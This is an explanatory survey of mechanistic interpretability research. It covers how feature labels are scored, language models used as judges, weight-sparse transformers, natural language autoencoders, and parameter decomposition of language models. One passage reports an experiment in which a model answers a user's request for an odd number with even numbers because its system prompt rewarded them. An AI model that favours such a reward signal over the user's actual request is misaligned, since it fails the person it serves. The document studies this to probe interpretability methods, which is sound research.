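The average is more reliable than the score for any one feature, because the human judges saw only about 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature. If the true accuracy for a feature is 65%, a score based on 10 sets has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The judges were also researchers who knew the field, so other people might do worse.

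Interpretability researchers have adapted a similar task, long used by psychologists to study perception, for vision networks. Borowski and colleagues, and later Zimmermann and colleagues, showed people pairs of images and asked which one strongly activates a particular unit. Paulo and Belrose suggest that a network is interpretable if people are accurate on such tasks and agree with one another. Scores from the two designs aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% with two images but 20% with five passages. Someone who recognises the pattern 56% of the time and guesses otherwise would score about 78% with two images and 65% with five passages.

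Intruder detection can also test whether the strength of a feature's activation is meaningful. Paulo and Belrose used five passages that all activated the same feature, one of which, the intruder, activated it more or less strongly than the other four. If the feature were a simple on-off switch for one concept, the judge could only guess and would be right 20% of the time. A language model found the intruder 51% of the time when the four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest tenth, but only about 13% of the time when the four were weak and the intruder strong. Strength seems to matter for many features, though not as a simple scale, and a label such as "active on X" leaves this out.

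### Weight components and their labels

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Goodfire used intruder detection to compare its weight components with transcoder features, with a language model as the judge. A weight component isn't obviously "active" or inactive on a token, so the researchers used an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much the output on that token depends on the component.

The components scored much better when the researchers ignored values below 0.1. They then did about as well as features from transcoders trained in the usual way, one layer at a time, and better than features from transcoders trained to match the model's final output. The cut-off is reasonable, because leaving out components with values below 0.1, rather than only those with a value of 0, raised the decomposition's loss at predicting text only from 2.94 to 2.95. But the result depends on the cut-off,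 and showing that the parts are about equally coherent doesn't show that either method found the right ones.

The researchers also found mistakes in the labels that a language model had written for the components. Two components in an attention layer tend to respond just after the first token of a text, but their labels missed this, perhaps because position is harder to notice in a set of excerpts than a shared word. Another component matters when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, but its label didn't mention this. It was one of the main contributors to the prediction "her" after "The princess lost". A fourth component's label suggested that it was active only inside mathematical formulas, but the component also responded weakly to words like "proof" and "Newton" outside them.

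The researchers noticed these errors because they were studying those components. With about 10,000 components in use, most labels won't be examined this closely. It makes sense to treat an automatic label as a first guess and to check it by hand if an important conclusion depends on it.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can practically test thousands of features only if a language model replaces the human judge, so it matters how well the two agree. On intruder detection, the scores that Paulo and Belrose obtained from Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. Two human judges who scored a smaller set of features had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69. The human judges mostly did better than Claude, so its scores probably understate how understandable the features are. The choice of model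 also matters, since Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ones.

Language models agree less with human judges when they have to assess reasoning. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had two people and two language models rate explanations of circuits, then compared the lower human score with the lower model score using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two judges agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.75. Kappa was 0.86 for task accuracy and 0.75 for the quality of descriptions, but only 0.48 for whether the plan for validating the explanation was sound. The two people also agreed with each other less about the plans, so the low kappa is partly because the plans are hard to judge.

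Language models are even less reliable as substitutes for people when asked for opinions. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) describes a user study of two non-mechanistic kinds of explanation: LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input influenced a prediction, and explanations that point to similar examples. Language models and people gave significantly different ratings of how satisfying, complete and useful the explanations were. A language model is therefore a reasonable substitute on tasks with a right answer, such as finding an intruder, but a poor guide to whether people will feel that they understand something.

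None of these scores shows that a person can follow a whole explanation. A direct test would be to give readers an account of a circuit and ask them to predict the network's output on new prompts, or after an ablation. Wang and colleagues did something like this informally when they used their account of the IOI circuit to predict which sentences would mislead GPT-2 small. A proper study would compare readers who hadn't helped to write the explanation with people who had seen only examples of the network's behaviour.

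### Labels for untrained networks

A feature can have an accurate label even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. Some of these versions were the models before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size, either everywhere or everywhere except in the tables that convert tokens to and from activations. As a control, they ran the trained models with fresh random noise in place of every token.

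A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing. The score was the probability that the judge would rank a random correct highlighting above a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed close to 0.5. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the features came from training.

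This is probably because information about each word survives a pass through random layers, as with the probes on randomised copies of BERT. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for "Tuesday", and the label "the word 'Tuesday'" will be accurate but won't help explain what the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they used entropy to measure how each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. It was usually lower in the random models and didn't rise in the same way, which suggests that their features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

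Several points partly answer this objection. First, the labels for a random network may be true, and Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder might faithfully describe the simple computation such a network performs. Second, label scores sometimes do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Earlier researchers found a clear difference in one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in the smallest Pythia models than in the largest. Third, sparse autoencoders extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts don't correspond to single tokens as neatly as many language concepts do.

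These replies support the labels but don't justify using their average score as evidence of learned mechanisms. Intruder detection probably has the same problem, since when four passages share a highlighted word, it is easy to pick out a fifth that lacks it. A researcher can repeat the whole procedure on a randomized copy of the network, then look at features that respond to many different tokens and have no counterpart in the copy.

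### Training networks to be readable

Some researchers try to make neural networks easier to understand by changing how they are trained. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models similar to GPT-2 that are trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares models by cutting each one down to the smallest circuits that can still do a set of simple tasks. It reports that the circuits in weight-sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well.

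In one task, a model trained on Python code has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has just nine parts. Five are channels, or single numbers, in the residual stream, two are MLP neurons, and two are channels in an attention layer. It works like this:

1. Separate channels record single and double quotation marks.
2. The two neurons turn these into one signal that means "this is a quotation mark" and another that says which kind it is.
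3. The attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second to the end of the string.
4. The model predicts the matching mark.

The circuit still does the task when the researchers remove everything else, and the model fails when they delete only the circuit's edges. This explanation does well on all three questions because each part has a description, the description covers what the part does, and the whole circuit fits on a whiteboard.

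Circuits for harder tasks are less complete. In one such task, the model works out the type of a variable called "current". It first copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it as a set, and later uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. OpenAI says the explanations of such circuits are partial but still predict the model's behaviour. A small circuit can also be misleading. J. Drori warned in the title of a 2026 post that weight-sparse circuits "may be interpretable yet unfaithful" (cited in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*).

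For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler and easier to read but makes the model worse at predicting text. A larger model can improve on both, but the researchers haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a post presenting *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a member of the team calls the models "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and doubts that anyone will ever pretrain a frontier model this way. The team hopes instead to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. It also has early results from training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations.

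### When a single weight matters

Weight-sparse models also make it possible to ask for a description of each weight. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim published a method that tests whether a short rule can say when a weight matters, across all the text a model was trained on and not just for one task. For each weight, it does the following:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change at every token.
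2. Collect the places that account for 90% of the change, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Ask a language model for 100 candidate rules, written as short Python functions, that pick out such places.
4. Score each rule, keep the best one and test it on new text.

To score a rule, the researchers switch the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight always off and $L_f$ the loss with it on only where rule $f$ applies, then

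$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

They calculate the same quantity with the weight on only where the rule does not apply, and call it the inverse. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3000 to 2.3010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3001, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply lowers the loss to 2.3008, an inverse of 0.2. The score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. The rule "always" would get the maximum score of 1, so the researchers reject any rule that applies to more than half of all tokens.

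The final test uses ten more text samples that the language model hasn't seen. A weight counts as robustly interpretable only if its rule's average score on these samples is reliably high. The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed at each stage.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
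| Dense version of the story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

If the researchers had not tested on new text, they would have counted 30 times as many interpretable weights in Pythia as they did with the strictest test. Lasting differences between weights accounted for 85% to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models but 47% in Pythia, so about half of the variation in Pythia depended on which text the researchers happened to use.

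The rules are simple. For example, one weight in OpenAI's model matters when the current token is "import" or "from", and this rule has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. The rules can also add detail to a feature's label. One neuron seemed to detect numbers in general, but its nine nonzero input weights had separate rules, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

The test is strict, but passing it shows only that a rule can describe when a weight matters, not what the weight does. Most of the weights failed even in the sparse models. The true share of understandable weights may be higher, because the rules use only nearby tokens and can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person" or "this token is inside an open string". The pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the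 four networks stayed in the same order. The low rates for dense models don't show that those models are impossible to understand, since individual weights may be the wrong parts to describe.

### Turning activations into text and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders leave the original model unchanged and train other models to describe it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models, both starting as copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second receives only that text and tries to rebuild the vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model when the rebuilt vector closely matches the original, while the second learns to rebuild vectors more accurately.

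They measure the match by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}}.$$

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. After initial training on summaries of the text the original model was reading, the score was 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

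The two models could score well by developing a private code, in which the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, and then rebuilt the activations from the altered text. The match became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

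They also tested whether the text accurately describes anything about how the original model behaves. After Claude Opus 4.6 had written the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the explanation suggested that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the edit succeeded only about half the time.

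Adding "mouse" to the text might have just made that word more likely, so a second experiment is more convincing. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no particular number, so it probably changed something the model used to choose one.

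The explanations are easy to read but often wrong in their details. They contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate. That rate didn't fall during training, and the writing got worse. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough for deletion to be a reliable check on individual claims.

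A good reconstruction is also limited evidence that the text describes what the model is thinking about. The second model contains the early layers of the original, so it could probably rebuild much of the activation from an explanation that just restated the input. Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction scores of the three models tested, but its explanations did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information the researchers expected. Even a perfect description of an activation would cover only what the model represents at one point, not how the model computed it. The method seems best for suggesting hypotheses. For example, it led Anthropic to suspect that faulty training data had caused an early version of Opus 4.6 to answer English prompts in other languages, and the researchers then found the data.

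### Whether there is something to understand

All this work assumes that people can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it.

The argument for the conjecture is that regular behaviour can be compressed. A table of a pendulum's positions can be very long, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce it. Similarly, a network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, so what it does should have a shorter description than a full record of its arithmetic. The conjecture doesn't cover answers that a network has memorised.

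But a short account can be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. A network might also generalise using concepts that are alien to people. Ayonrinde has proposed teaching people such concepts, which could widen the range of explanations that count as understandable. But this teaching would also make the conjecture harder to refute, because its defenders could always say that people need more of it.

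The evidence for the conjecture is mixed. Researchers have found understandable algorithms in networks that detect curves, combine permutations and close quotation marks, but they chose those cases partly because the tasks were simple. ARC's researchers still can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters, though someone may eventually do so. The conjecture is a reasonable basis for research, but any particular readable explanation still needs its own evidence.

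Even when a readable explanation exists, a more faithful one may be much longer. The model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Goodfire found a graph of six weight components that also predicts "her". Four carry the information that the princess is female, and two carry the information that "lost" is often followed by a pronoun. With everything else removed, they give "her" a probability of 0.895. They also work for "The lady lost".

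The six-part account is easy to follow, but it leaves out whatever makes the model less certain, so its probability is too high. It also implies that the other components don't matter. When the researchers searched for the most harmful way to remove those components fully or partly, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. In the same kind of test, a graph with 150 components gave a probability of 0.443, but Goodfire didn't try to explain all of it. The test may be too harsh, since Goodfire acknowledges that a strong enough search can exploit random interference and make a good explanation fail. Still, the six components are best presented as a summary of the largest influences, alongside the size of the fuller graph and the probabilities for both.

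## Separating independent computations in the weights

Both of Goodfire's graphs for "The princess lost" use weight components as their units. If those units don't match the model's own computations, the graphs can't separate those computations, so the choice of units needs its own justification. Neurons, attention heads and layers are poor units because one computation can involve several of them, and each can take part in several computations.

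A 2 × 2 weight matrix is enough to show the problem:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix on the right multiplies (2, 1) by the input's component along (0.6, 0.8). The second multiplies (1, −1) by the input's component along (0.8, −0.6). For the input (3, 4), the first gives (10, 5) and the second gives (0, 0). For (4, −3), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (5, −5). If every input lies along one of these two directions, the full matrix performs two independent computations. But each of its four weights combines parts of both computations, and both output neurons are involved in each.

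Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights into a sum of simple pieces, such as rank-one matrices, which each read one direction and write one direction. Braun and colleagues argue that the weights are the natural place to look for mechanisms, because training creates mechanisms by changing the weights. The full set of weights does everything the network does and a set of zeros does nothing, so a single mechanism should be a set of weights somewhere in between. Standard factorisations aren't enough. For example, singular value decomposition can't find more parts than the rank of the matrix, so it can't find five mechanisms in a matrix of rank two.

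### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues published the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. They wanted the shortest description of the mechanisms a network uses on each input. Each component was a set of weights as large as the network itself. During training, they used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output, kept the few with the highest estimates, and adjusted those until their sum gave the network's output. They also trained the components to add up to the original weights and to have low rank.

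*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with this. It takes too much memory, since 10,000 components for a 67-million-parameter model would contain 670 billion numbers. Someone must choose in advance how many components to keep, and the results are sensitive to that choice. Gradients also often poorly predict what would happen if a component were absent.

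Their replacement, from June 2025, splits each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

where $V_c$ is the direction that subcomponent $c$ reads and $U_c$ the direction it writes. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but one subcomponent needs only 1,536 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

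A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, gives each one a causal importance value $g$ between 0 and 1 for every input. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, fully or partly, should leave the output unchanged. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay at full strength. An ablation mask $m$ then multiplies the subcomponent:

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

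If $g$ is 0.4, the mask can be anything from 0.4 to 1. Training draws $r$ at random and compares the masked network's output with the original's. A penalty pushes every $g$ towards 0, so a subcomponent keeps a high $g$ only if weakening it changes the output.

Random sampling rarely produces the worst-case mask. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Goodfire, May 2026) added an adversarial search that adjusts $r$ to make the error as large as possible. When a decomposition was trained without this search, running the search afterwards could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

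### Four demands and five loss terms

Goodfire's adversarial version makes four demands, and its training minimises a weighted sum of five loss terms.

| Demand | Loss terms |
|---|---|
| The components sum to the model's weights | Squared size of whatever the subcomponents leave out |
| Few components matter on any input | Sum of the importance values, each raised to a power $p$ |
| Every set containing the components that matter is enough to give the output | KL divergence from the original under random masks, and under adversarial masks |
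| Each component is simple | Penalty on subcomponents that matter often |

To meet the first demand, the method puts any difference between a matrix and the sum of its subcomponents into a remainder, so the subcomponents and remainder always add up exactly to the matrix. The remainder's causal importance is fixed at 0, which allows the masks to remove it, so it can't contain anything necessary for the model's computation.

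For the second, the power $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The penalty on an importance of 0.1 therefore rises from 0.01 to about 0.40, which discourages leaving many subcomponents slightly important.

The fourth demand rules out calling the whole network one component, which would easily meet the other three. Restricting subcomponents to rank one helps enforce this, but the weights for two unrelated computations can sometimes add up to a rank-one matrix. Suppose such a subcomponent matters at eight positions in a batch of text, four for each computation. Splitting it in two doesn't change the second loss term, since $4 + 4 = 8$. The frequency penalty is proportional to $s \log_2(1 + s)$, where $s$ is the number of positions at which a subcomponent fully matters. This expression equals 25.4 for the combined subcomponent and 18.6 for the two halves together, so training favours the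 split.

### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

Suppose a token's logit is 10, and two components contribute +3 and −3 to it. Removing both leaves the logit at 10, so both would count as unneeded in a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together. But removing only the first gives 7 and removing only the second gives 13, so both count as important under Goodfire's third demand. This seems right, because the network computes both contributions, and anyone who later deletes only one of them will change the output.

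The same example shows why the adversarial search is useful. If each component keeps a random fraction of its strength, the error averages 1, while the worst case is 3. With 100 such pairs, the random errors mostly cancel, so the total averages about 10, but the worst case is 300.

The third demand also rules out a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. Suppose a network computes $y = 2x$ with a single weight of 2, and its training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. That weight could be split into three components with a weight of 2, one for each input, and a fourth with a weight of −4 that never matters, since the four add up to 2. Only one component matters on each input, and on its own it gives the correct output. But if a second input's component is switched on too, the weight becomes 4 and the output doubles.

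As *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out, someone could construct a table like this without looking inside the network. The table would give no information about new inputs. The demand also makes it possible to combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of components explains the first input and another explains the second, the two sets together should still give approximately the right output on both.

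### Toy models with known mechanisms

The first tests used a small network that compresses five numbers into two dimensions and reconstructs them. Most of the inputs are usually zero, and each column of the first weight matrix matters only when its input is nonzero, so the five columns are the expected mechanisms. Braun and colleagues recovered the columns' directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but the components they found were about 11% too short. Bushnaq and colleagues raised the similarity to 1.000 and reduced the shortfall to under 1%.

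They then inserted a matrix that copies the two middle numbers. Their method correctly found five subcomponents for the first matrix and two for the inserted one, and left the spare subcomponents close to zero. The attribution-based method failed on this network.

In a harder case, a network with only 50 neurons approximates 100 functions, each of the form $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so individual neurons must contribute to several functions. Bushnaq and colleagues split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. The weights in each subcomponent closely matched those the network used for that function. They got similar results when the neurons were divided between two or three layers, so the method can find a computation that spans layers.

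The result for the matrix leading out of the neurons is less clear. Braun and colleagues had split it into about 100 components, but the stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that all acted together as one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the newer result is correct and attribute the older one to a poor choice of how many components to keep. However, they had been unsure beforehand which result to expect, so this part of the experiment didn't test the method against a known mechanism. The newer result also depended on a setting, because too strong a penalty on importance again split the matrix into roughly one piece per function. Goodfire later found that this splitting largely disappeared once the masks could no longer become slightly negative.

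### A 67-million-parameter language model

Goodfire applied the adversarial version to 24 weight matrices in a four-layer language model, excluding the tables that convert tokens to and from activations. Goodfire supplied 38,912 subcomponents, and training used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, mattered at each token position. The average ranged from 19 of 848 in the second layer to 92 of 3,472 in the last.

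The network that assigns the importance values is much larger than the model it helps to explain. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, and it can read the model's activations at every position, including later ones. A network this large could do much of the model's computation itself by switching on whichever subcomponents gave the right answer. The masks limit this because an importance value sets only a subcomponent's minimum strength, so the network can't keep any subcomponent off.

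Goodfire also compared the weight decomposition with transcoders, both trained to match the model's final output. The researchers replaced all four MLP blocks at once and gave each replacement either the original activations or ones already altered by earlier replacements. When tested under the condition used in their training, the best transcoders raised the loss by as little as 0.18, less than the weight decomposition did. But transcoders trained on the original activations raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 when given altered ones. The weight decomposition, with every subcomponent of nonzero importance kept, raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions. This suggests that the transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, whereas the weight subcomponents reproduced the MLPs more directly.

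### Computations spread over several heads

Attention is a good test of whether the method can find computations that don't follow the architecture. A head computes how much one token should draw on another by applying a query matrix to the first token and a key matrix to the second. Since both matrices are sums of subcomponents, the head's attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs.

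One of these pairs directs attention to recent tokens. The query subcomponent matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. Researchers who study heads would normally call the one that places about 60% of its attention on the previous token the "previous token head". They could then overlook the same operation in the other heads.

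The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. So one head contributes to several computations, and each computation uses several heads.

A more specialised query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". One of its partners responds to "it", and together they detect phrases like "it is", mostly in two of the six heads. The detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

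Goodfire also found that most of the layer's attention subcomponents have weights in every head. This is weak evidence because the method lets every subcomponent span all the heads, and the training doesn't reward subcomponents for staying within one head. The ablation of the recent-token subcomponent is much better evidence.

### Feature splitting

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders often find more features simply because researchers make their dictionaries larger. In this process, called feature splitting, one general feature breaks up into many narrow ones. It happens because training rewards accurate reconstruction with few features active at a time.

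Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle. A sparse autoencoder could describe any point with four features (up, down, left and right), usually with two of them active. With eight features spaced evenly around the circle, it could use only the nearest one, but the error could reach 38% of the circle's radius. With 80 features, it could still use only the nearest one, and the error would never exceed about 4%. The 80-feature autoencoder is sparser than the four-feature one and more accurate than the eight-feature one, but it splits one continuous quantity into 80 separate times of day.

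Suppose a weight matrix copies this point unchanged, and someone splits the matrix into 80 rank-one pieces in the same way. Keeping only the nearest piece would give almost the right output. But the other 79 would count as unneeded, and switching them all on would make the output 40 times too large. This split therefore fails the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. Sparse autoencoders have no equivalent requirement, because their features don't have to add up to any part of the original network.

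*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tested whether the difference holds in practice by repeating the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count includes only subcomponents active at least once per million tokens, so it is lower than 9,972.) Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. For comparison, the researchers used transcoders, not sparse autoencoders, and found that the number of features in use rose almost in proportion when they increased the number available from about 4,000 to 32,000.

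They also found that 57.0% of per-layer transcoder features in the smaller versions had several close matches in the larger ones, compared with only 2.7% of weight subcomponents. The 2.7% is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because a subcomponent with no match also counts as not having split, and subcomponents from different runs are only moderately similar. Between runs with different random starts, the average best cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.52 for those they read, compared with about 0.13 before training. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. The stable count is therefore good evidence against splitting, but it is not evidence that every run finds the same parts.

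### "The princess lost her crown"

The six components in Goodfire's small graph for "The princess lost" form two routes. On the first, subcomponents in the first MLP block detect from "princess" that the person is female, and the last attention layer carries this information to "lost". Removing the final subcomponent on this route from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". On the second route, two subcomponents in the third MLP block respond to the verb.

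Goodfire found these six subcomponents with a search that removed all the others. Another search, in which the selected subcomponents also had to withstand random and adversarial masks, kept 150. The probability of "her" is 0.586 in the full model. The table shows this probability when the remaining subcomponents are absent, have random strengths, or have the most harmful strengths that a short search could find.

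| Subcomponents kept | Others absent | Others random | Others adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" when nothing else is running, but they don't suppress the routes that lead to other words. Random masks could not replace the adversarial search. A graph built with random masks alone had 14 subcomponents and also fell below 0.0005.

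The larger graph is clearly better, but it doesn't explain the model's uncertainty either, because both searches selected for a high probability of "her" rather than one close to 0.586. The adversarial search also ran for only four steps, and a longer one might lower the 0.443.

The researchers ran the same analysis on "The prince lost", after which the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The larger graph had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the princess graph at the same positions. The route that carries the female attribute was absent. A small graph of six subcomponents again predicted the right pronoun, but its gender route was less specific, responding in both male and female contexts. When the researchers used these six on the princess sentence, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something marks the person as female.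 This hypothesis is useful, but it rests on two sentences and on small graphs that fail the adversarial test.

### How strong the adversary should be

The full decomposition also fails if the adversarial search runs long enough. Goodfire measured the KL divergence from the original model after different numbers of search steps.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
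| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so an explanation that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps, changing only the parts marked as unneeded makes the output far worse than that uniform distribution.

Some of this failure may be acceptable. Circuits that the model isn't using on a particular input still add a little interference. These contributions mostly cancel, like the small error terms in the proofs, but an adversary can remove the negative ones and keep the positive ones. The output could then change even though no single circuit does anything worth describing, and a fully robust explanation would have to include all of these circuits.

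To make this harder, Goodfire's evaluation uses the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch. Interference varies from text to text, so masks tuned to one text should do little harm to the others, while a real flaw in the decomposition should show up in many of them. The researchers suggest requiring enough robustness for the ablations people are likely to use in practice. This is reasonable for someone planning a particular edit, but it doesn't set a general threshold. Anyone reporting robustness should therefore state how long the search ran, and preferably give results for several lengths.

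### Rank and description length

Rank is a convenient measure of simplicity, but it can lump separate computations together or split a single one. Goodfire noticed that some subcomponents seemed to perform two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along or against the direction they read. In a theoretical construction, eight separate circuits that share the same source or target neurons add up to a single rank-one matrix. The frequency penalty is meant to separate such cases. A rotation in a plane, however, is one simple operation whose matrix has rank two, so the method needs at least two subcomponents to represent it.

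To put such pieces back together, the researchers group subcomponents by description length. If there are $k$ groups, and group $i$ matters at $s_i$ positions and has rank $r_i$, the total cost is

$$\sum_i s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i\right).$$

The first part is the number of bits needed to say which group matters, and the second is the length of the description of the group's weights. The constant $\alpha$ weights the second part against the first. Suppose there are 1,024 groups, and two rank-one subcomponents each matter at the same 100 positions. Their total description length is $2{,}000 + 200\alpha$ if they are kept separate and about $1{,}000 + 200\alpha$ if they are merged, so merging helps for any $\alpha$. If each still matters at 100 positions but they share only 50, the merged group matters at 150 positions and its description length is $1{,}500 + 300\alpha$. Merging then helps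 only if $\alpha$ is below 5.

The boundaries between components therefore depend partly on a number that the researchers chose and did not tune carefully. They rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents were readable on their own. A more basic problem is that a short description of the weights isn't necessarily a short description of the computation, since the nonlinear steps between the matrices can combine simple parts in complicated ways. The researchers say they have no general measure of a component's computational simplicity.

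### Decomposing only what some inputs use

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey introduced a version, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, that finds only the parts the model uses on a chosen set of inputs. The rest of each weight matrix goes into one catch-all component. On the chosen inputs, the adversary can remove the catch-all, so the subcomponents must reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays on and the importance penalty still applies to the subcomponents. This makes them less likely to interfere with unrelated inputs.

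The ordinary text is essential because without it, the subcomponents can have arbitrary weights in any direction the chosen inputs never use. When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained only on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the subcomponents reproduced the right completions, "np" and "pd", but removing them badly disrupted the model on other text.

They also decomposed the parts of Goodfire's model that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model containing only these had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested.

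In a 12-layer model, the targeted method found 248 subcomponents for the two import prompts. Removing those specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. The researchers then chose two pairs of subcomponents and swapped the directions they write, with some rescaling. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". This is strong evidence that the subcomponents do what the explanation claims, because training did not optimise for successful swaps and the researchers tried only these two pairs. However, short memorised phrases are an easy case for the method.

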